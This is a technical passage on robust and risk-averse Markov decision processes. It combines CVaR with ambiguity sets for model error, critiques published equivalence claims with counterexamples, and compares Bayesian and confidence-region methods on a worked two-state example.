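With mini-batches, Ruszczyński and Zhang bound the regret after K episodes of H steps by a multiple of d^1.5 H n^(H−1) √K. The number of states does not appear in this bound, but n^(H−1) replaces the factor 1/τ^(H−1) in the exploration bounds for CVaR. Even with n = 2 and ten steps, n^(H−1) is 512. Because regret grows with √K, the number of episodes needed for a given average accuracy grows with the square of this factor, which is about 260,000. They demonstrate the method on an assignment problem and on a multi-armed bandit with a short horizon, which keeps this factor small.

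## Adding an ambiguity set for the error in the estimated model

Applying CVaR to an estimated kernel P̂ protects a planner from bad luck under P̂, but it covers errors in P̂ only when the density-ratio limit happens to be loose enough. In the two-state example at τ = 0.2, an estimate of 0.05 for the probability of B gives risky a value of 8.16. This is below its true mean of 9.17 but well above its true iterated CVaR of 6.90, the value the planner wanted. Protecting against both bad luck and a wrong kernel requires two nested worst cases.

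### Robust CVaR

For each state and action, let 𝒰(s, a) be the set of next-state distributions that the planner thinks could be the true one. The robust CVaR of V is its lowest CVaR over this set, and the Bellman operator becomes

(TV)(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ min over P̃ in 𝒰(s, a) of CVaR_τ(V under P̃) }.

One can picture two adversaries who act in turn. The first replaces P̂ with some P̃ from 𝒰(s, a), which represents the error in the estimate. The second raises probabilities in P̃ by a factor of up to 1/τ, which represents bad luck. Both want to lower the value, so they are equivalent to a single adversary who may choose any distribution Q such that, for some P̃ in 𝒰(s, a), Q(s′) ≤ P̃(s′)/τ for every s′.

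This combined set does not depend on V, so the earlier proof still shows that T is a γ-contraction with a unique fixed point, and the same stopping rules apply. For a fixed policy, the fixed point is the lowest iterated CVaR over all kernels whose rows lie in the sets 𝒰(s, a), by the same argument used to express iterated CVaR as a worst-case mean.

### Two limits that multiply

Suppose the planner believes that no true probability is more than K times its estimate, with K ≥ 1. The robust CVaR is then an ordinary CVaR under P̂ at a lower level:

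min over P̃ ≤ K P̂ of CVaR_τ(V under P̃) = CVaR_{τ/K}(V under P̂).

One half of the proof is immediate. If Q ≤ P̃/τ and P̃ ≤ K P̂, then Q ≤ (K/τ) P̂, so a single CVaR adversary at level τ/K can choose any Q that the two adversaries can produce together.

For the other half, take any distribution Q with Q ≤ (K/τ) P̂. The first adversary needs a distribution P̃ that lies between τQ and K P̂ in every state. The entries of τQ sum to τ ≤ 1 and those of K P̂ sum to K ≥ 1, so the entries sum to 1 at some point on the line segment between them. That point is a valid P̃, and the second adversary can turn it into Q.

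A planner with this kind of uncertainty can use the same algorithm with a lower τ. For τ = 0.2 and K = 1.5, the level to use is 0.133. A single level can therefore have several interpretations. Iterated CVaR at level 0.1 under P̂ protects against the worst tenth of outcomes if P̂ is exact, against the worst fifth if the true probabilities may be up to twice the estimates, and only against a low mean if they may be up to ten times the estimates.

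TV balls behave differently, because they limit the probability moved and not the ratio. Suppose there are two next states, the worse one has estimated probability p̂, and the ball has radius r. The first adversary raises p̂ to p̂ + r and the second divides by τ, so the altered probability is

min{ 1, (p̂ + r)/τ }, compared with min{ 1, K p̂/τ } for the density-ratio limit.

At p̂ = 0.1, a TV radius of 0.05 and a density-ratio limit of K = 1.5 both raise the altered probability of B from 0.5 to 0.75 and lower the value of always playing risky from 6.90 to 5.97. At p̂ = 0, the TV adversary still raises the altered probability of B to 0.25, but the density-ratio adversary leaves it at 0.

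With more than two next states, the planner can still sort them by value. It gives the worst state a probability of r/τ, then fills the remaining 1 − r/τ from the lowest value up, with the usual allowances P̂(s′)/τ. If r is at least τ, the worst state gets all the probability. The order of the two adversaries matters. If r were moved only after the tail average, the error would no longer be multiplied by 1/τ, and B would get a probability of 0.55 instead of 0.75.

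### Why the rule fails for the CVaR of the total

Ni and Lai state the same rule for static CVaR. Their planner minimises the worst-case CVaR of the total discounted cost over kernels whose density ratio to the nominal kernel is at most K at every transition. They claim that this worst-case CVaR equals the static CVaR under the nominal kernel at level τ/K.

Two bad events in a row are enough to test the claim. Suppose each has probability 0.1 and a loss of 1 occurs only if both happen. Take K = 2 and τ = 1, so that the only adversary is the one that alters the kernel. It doubles both probabilities, so the worst expected loss is 0.2² = 0.04, whereas the static CVaR at level 1/2 is 0.1²/0.5 = 0.02. With ten such events, the worst expected loss would be 2¹⁰ times the nominal expected loss, while the static CVaR would be only twice the nominal expected loss.

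The static CVaR is neither an upper nor a lower bound. If either event alone causes the loss, the adversary can raise the probability of loss from 0.19 to 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, which is below the static CVaR of 0.38.

The cause is that Ni and Lai confuse a limit on each transition with static CVaR's single limit on the whole run. They apply the CVaR adversary's limit of 1/τ to each transition too, which defines iterated CVaR. Their result is correct for iterated CVaR, because the composition rule then applies at every step. At level 1/2, iterated CVaR gives 0.04 in the first case and 0.36 in the second.

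Ni and Lai also let K vary with the state and action, which is useful because a planner usually has more data on some pairs than on others. For iterated CVaR, this requires only a separate level τ/K(s, a) for each pair. For static CVaR, they define a new risk measure, NCVaR, and extend the operator of Chow and colleagues on pairs of state and risk level. The two operators are the same at K = 1, so the counterexample of Hau and colleagues applies to the extended operator too. For K above 1, the risk level in their recursion can reach K, but they define the value function only for levels up to 1.

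The paper's second equivalence concerns a KL ball of radius k around P̂. The paper claims that the combined adversary's Q has a KL divergence from P̂ of at most log(1/τ) + k/τ, and concludes that the problem is equivalent to EVaR at level τ exp(−k/τ). This equivalence fails even at k = 0, where it would make CVaR and EVaR identical, although the EVaR adversary has a larger set of distributions to choose from.

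The inequality also fails. Take P̂ = (0.5, 0.5), P̃ = (0.6, 0.4), τ = 0.6 and Q = (1, 0). The divergence of P̃ from P̂ is 0.020, so the claimed limit is 0.544, but the divergence of Q from P̂ is log 2 ≈ 0.693. The claimed limit would follow if every term in the sum Σ P̃ log(P̃/P̂) were positive, but some terms are negative, and Q can put zero probability on the states where they occur. The positive terms add up to at most k + √(k/2). Replacing k with k + √(k/2) gives a correct limit, 0.71 in the example, and a valid lower bound on the one-step robust CVaR, though not an equality.

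The simulations use a 64 × 53 grid with 80 obstacles. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.95, each safe step costs 1 and each collision costs 40. With τ = 0.48 and K = 2, Ni and Lai solve for a CVaR level of 0.24 and an EVaR level of 0.03. (Their formula gives an EVaR level of 0.11 if exp(k) = 2 and 0.007 if k = 2.) They show maps of the value function and one path for each method. The costs rise and the paths get longer. The paths also run closer to the obstacles, which is odd for a cautious planner. Ni and Lai never run the policies under a kernel other than the nominal one, so the experiment shows that a lower level changes the plan, but not that the new plan performs better when the model is wrong.

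### Letting the data set the radius

A planner with n samples of a state-action pair can calculate how large a TV ball around P̂ has to be to contain the true distribution with high probability. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, give an elementary derivation:

1. Fix a group of next states. By Hoeffding's inequality, the observed share of samples in the group exceeds its true probability by r or more with probability at most exp(−2nr²).
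2. The TV distance between P̂ and P is the largest such excess over all groups, and there are at most 2^S groups.
3. There are SA pairs of state and action. If SA × 2^S × exp(−2nr²) = δ, then all the balls contain the true rows at once with probability at least 1 − δ.

Solving for the radius gives

r = √( log(SA 2^S/δ) / (2n) ).

They write the result for the L1 distance, which is twice the TV distance. The term 2^S makes the radius large. With 50 states, 5 actions, δ = 0.05 and 50 samples per state-action pair, r is 0.66, so the adversary may move up to about two thirds of the probability. If we knew in advance how the states rank by value, we would need to consider only S groups of states, each containing every state above some rank, and the radius would fall to 0.35.

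When every ball contains the true row, the fixed point is a lower bound on the policy's true value. Let π be any policy, W its robust value, and T^π the true iterated-CVaR operator for π. The robust operator minimises over a set that includes the true row, so W ≤ T^π W. Since T^π is monotone, applying it repeatedly gives W ≤ T^π W ≤ T^π T^π W ≤ …, which converges to the true value V^π. The argument holds for all policies at once, so it also holds for the one the planner picked using the data. Petrik and Russell prove the result for the ordinary mean, but the proof uses only monotonicity and contraction, which hold for every τ.

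Confidence in the guarantee does not fall as the horizon grows, because the planner estimates the kernel only once. If all the balls contain the true rows, the inequality W ≤ T^π W holds at every step, and the contraction property extends the one-step guarantee to all later steps. Yang (2018), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Stochastic Control*, makes the same point for systems with continuous states, where a single unknown disturbance distribution drives every transition.

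The price of the guarantee is a lower estimate. Any two distributions in a ball of radius r are at most 2r apart, so the earlier perturbation bound implies that the robust optimal value lies below the true one by at most

2γ r × span(V) / (τ(1 − γ)).

With r proportional to 1/√n, this gap closes as data accumulate. For expected rewards, Ramani (2023) proves in *Robust Markov decision processes with data-driven, distance-based ambiguity sets* that if the radius shrinks to zero, both the robust value and the true value of the robust policy converge to the true optimum. The result covers several distances, including TV, Hellinger and Wasserstein.

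A shrinking radius covers only sampling error. Wang and Zhou (2023), in *Bayesian Risk-Averse Q-Learning with Streaming Observations*, note that a training model can be wrong because of too little data or a change in the environment. More data from the old environment doesn't help with the second problem. If the new kernel may lie up to ρ from the old one in TV distance, the planner needs a radius of r + ρ, and ρ stays the same however large n becomes. Limits on density ratios multiply instead of adding. With ρ = 0.05 and unlimited data, the planner in the two-state example would always value risky at 5.97, while the true value is 6.90 if nothing has changed. The value of ρ has to be chosen from knowledge of how environments differ, because the old data contain no information about it.

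### Less cautious sets

Petrik and Russell argue that requiring the ambiguity set to be a confidence region is stricter than necessary. A set that contains the true row gives a valid lower bound for every policy and every value function, but the bound only has to hold for the policy and value function the planner returns. They propose two Bayesian alternatives that start from a posterior, the distribution over kernels obtained by updating a prior with the data.

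The first set is a credible region, the smallest ball around the posterior mean that contains the true row with posterior probability 1 − δ/(SA). The second, called RSVF, fits the set to the value function. For a given V, the planner finds a number g that the true mean next value exceeds with the same posterior probability. The set then only needs to contain one distribution whose mean next value is at most g. Because the value function also depends on the set, the algorithm repeatedly solves the robust MDP, adds the resulting value function to a list, and enlarges the sets until they meet this condition for every function on the list. The loop may not terminate, in which case the planner can use credible regions wherever the condition still fails.

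In their simplest experiment, one action leads to one of five states, worth 1 to 5, and they draw 200 data sets for each sample size. At 95% confidence, a lower bound that is no more cautious than necessary should fail about 5% of the time. The bounds from Hoeffding's inequality and from credible regions never failed, while RSVF's failed about 5% of the time. In two full MDPs (a swimmer in a river and a pest population), no robust method failed, so even RSVF was too cautious there, though its bounds were the tightest of the robust methods. Their main measure, the distance between the robust value and the true optimal value, shows how tight a guarantee is but not whether the tighter set leads to a better policy.

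Lobo, Zick and colleagues (2023), in *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, do without an explicit set. Their goal is the percentile criterion, the highest return that a policy exceeds with posterior probability 1 − δ. Optimising it exactly is NP-hard, so they use the operator

(TV)(s) = max over a of VaR_α[ Σ P̃(s′)(r + γV(s′)) ],

where P̃ is a random draw from the posterior for that state and action. VaR is monotone and translation invariant, which makes T a γ-contraction. With α = δ/S, the fixed point is a lower bound on the policy's return with posterior probability at least 1 − δ. A planner who also fears bad luck can replace the mean inside the brackets with CVaR_τ under P̃. The operator is still a γ-contraction, and the same proof then gives a lower bound on the true iterated CVaR.

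An example from Lobo and colleagues shows how conservative a credible region can be. Three next states have rewards of 0.25, 0.25 and −1, and the posterior mean probability of the third is about 0.05. The worst-case expected return over an 80% credible region is 0.025, but the planner exceeds about 0.15 (the paper prints 0.17) with 80% posterior probability. The region is too conservative because it has to extend in every direction, including those that don't lower the return. For large samples, Lobo and colleagues prove that any credible region must be larger than the set implied by VaR, in at least one direction, by a factor that grows like √S, where S is the number of next states. At α = 0.05 this factor is 2.5 for 10 next states and 5 for 50.

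Unlike Petrik and Russell, they compare the policies themselves. The table gives the 5th-percentile return over held-out posterior kernels, where higher is better.

| Method | River | Inventory | Pests, small | Pests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaR operator | 68.5 | 458.0 | −3,102 | −4,577 |
| Credible region | 67.3 | 369.7 | −5,615 | −6,013 |
| Credible region, weighted distance | 67.9 | 454.1 | −5,290 | −5,408 |
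| Soft-Robust (no guarantee) | 61.8 | 460.6 | −3,647 | −6,933 |
| Hoeffding region | 51.5 | 0 | −8,648 | −9,127 |

In three of the four problems, the VaR operator gives the best result or, in one case, a close second to a variant of itself that assumes a normal posterior. Soft-Robust, which maximises the average return over the posterior, beats it on inventory. At δ = 0.3, where the planner wants less protection, Soft-Robust also wins on the river and the larger pest problem. The Hoeffding region does worst in every case, which supports the complaint that its guarantee gives up too much return.

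These planners fix their beliefs before they act. In a Bayesian risk MDP, the planner also expects to learn while acting. The state includes the current posterior, which is updated after every observed transition. At each step, the planner applies a risk measure such as CVaR to the expected return as a function of the unknown kernel. Lin and Zhou (2023), in *Approximate Bilevel Difference Convex Programming for Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes*, prove that the resulting Bellman operator is also a γ-contraction. Because the posterior is a continuous variable, they solve the problem approximately on a finite and growing set of posteriors.

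They test it on a path-planning problem with 200 independent data sets of either 10 or 1,000 observations. The table gives the average cost over the data sets and, after the slash, the average cost over the worst 5% of them. Lower is better.

| Planner | 10 observations | 1,000 observations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts the estimate | 82.6 / 94.1 | 64.3 / 67.6 |
| Worst case over a set | 79.4 / 81.6 | 65.2 / 66.4 |
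| Bayesian, mean over the posterior | 70.1 / 85.7 | 64.2 / 66.3 |
| Bayesian, CVaR over the posterior at τ = 0.05 | 67.5 / 75.7 | 65.2 / 66.1 |

With 10 observations, caution improves the average as well as the tail. With 1,000, it raises the average cost by about 1 unit and barely improves the tail. Much of the gain with little data comes from the Bayesian treatment and the learning, since the risk-neutral Bayesian planner already cuts the average cost from 82.6 to 70.1. The robust planner in the second row cannot learn during the run, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the ambiguity set. Learning also takes more computation. The CVaR version takes about 2,640 seconds per data set, compared with 62 for the robust planner.

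Wang and Zhou keep the original states by holding the posterior fixed while planning and updating it whenever new observations arrive from the real environment. They apply VaR or CVaR to the posterior and prove that the fixed point approaches the true risk-neutral value as n, the number of observations of the least-observed state-action pair, grows. Their error bound shrinks like n^(−1/3), slower than the usual n^(−1/2), and its constants are large. In the two-state example, the bound falls below 10, the highest possible value, only after about 30 million observations of each pair.

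### The example with 50 samples

Suppose again that the planner knows safe is worth 8 and has 50 samples of risky, with γ = 0.9 and τ = 0.2. It plays risky when the altered probability of B is below 5/18, about 0.278. Without an ambiguity set, it plays risky if B occurred at most twice in the samples, which has a probability of 11%.

With K = 1.5, the condition becomes 1.5 p̂/0.2 < 0.278, so the planner plays risky, which is the wrong choice, only if B occurred at most once. This has a probability of 3.4%. With a TV radius of 0.05, the planner plays risky only if B never occurred, which has a probability of 0.5%. Both adversaries raise an accurate estimate from 0.1 to 0.15. The TV ball does better because it also adds 0.05 to the low estimates that cause the mistakes, while the density-ratio limit increases them by only half.

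No density-ratio set can bring the mistake rate below 0.5%, because such a set keeps an estimated probability of zero at zero for every K. A TV radius above 1/18 ≈ 0.056 removes the remaining mistakes, because the planner then rejects the risky action even if all 50 trials went well.

A prior can have the same effect. With a uniform prior on the probability of B, the posterior chance that this probability exceeds 1/18 is still 5.4% after 50 trials without B. A planner who combines the VaR operator at α = 0.05 with iterated CVaR therefore plays safe for every possible sample of 50 trials. At α = 0.1, the planner plays risky only if B never occurred, as with the TV radius of 0.05.

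Extra caution does no harm only if the risky action really is worse. Suppose the true probability of B is 0.02. The risky action then has an iterated CVaR of 9.17, and the planner loses 1.17 by choosing the safe action. The table gives the probability of a wrong choice and the average loss in both cases. The radius of 0.17 comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which gives 95% confidence that B's probability is no higher than the estimate plus 0.17.

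| Set | Most trips to B that still lead to risky | True probability 0.1 | True probability 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 11%, loss 0.12 | 8%, loss 0.09 |
| Density ratio, K = 1.5 | 1 | 3.4%, loss 0.04 | 26%, loss 0.31 |
| TV 0.05, risky only | 0 | 0.5%, loss 0.01 | 64%, loss 0.75 |
| TV 0.17, risky only | never plays risky | 0%, loss 0 | 100%, loss 1.17 |
| TV 0.05, both actions | 3 | 25%, loss 0.28 | 2%, loss 0.02 |

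The planner can make the right choice even when the set does not contain the true kernel. When the true probability of B is 0.1 and there is no set, the planner's value for risky is a valid lower bound on 6.90 in 57% of samples, and the planner makes the right choice in 89%. These figures rise to 75% and 96.6% with K = 1.5, and to 89% and 99.5% with the TV radius of 0.05. The radius of 0.17 gives a guarantee on the value that the decision does not need, and with it the planner could not play risky before about 490 samples, even if B never occurred.

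The last row of the table shows what happens if the safe action gets the same TV radius. The adversary can now send safe to B with probability 0.05/0.2 = 0.25, although safe never leads there in reality. The value of always playing safe falls from 8 to 0.8/0.1225 ≈ 6.53, and the planner accepts up to three trips to B. It now makes the wrong choice with probability 25%, more than twice the probability with no ambiguity set. The radius adds 0.25 to the altered probability of B under both actions, so the difference between those probabilities stays the same. But it also lowers the value of A, which narrows the gap in value between A and B and makes a trip to B look less harmful.

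The density-ratio limit avoids this problem because safe has only one observed next state, so the adversary cannot alter its transition. The planner can also restrict the TV ball to next states that have occurred in the data, as Petrik and Russell do for the Hoeffding sets in their experiments. Safe then keeps its value of 8 and the probability of a wrong choice returns to 0.5%, but the planner has no protection against a bad transition that the data have missed. Without such a restriction, the planner needs more data on safe. If the radius shrinks like 1/√n from 0.05 at 50 samples, about 940 samples of safe are enough to bring the probability back to 0.5%.
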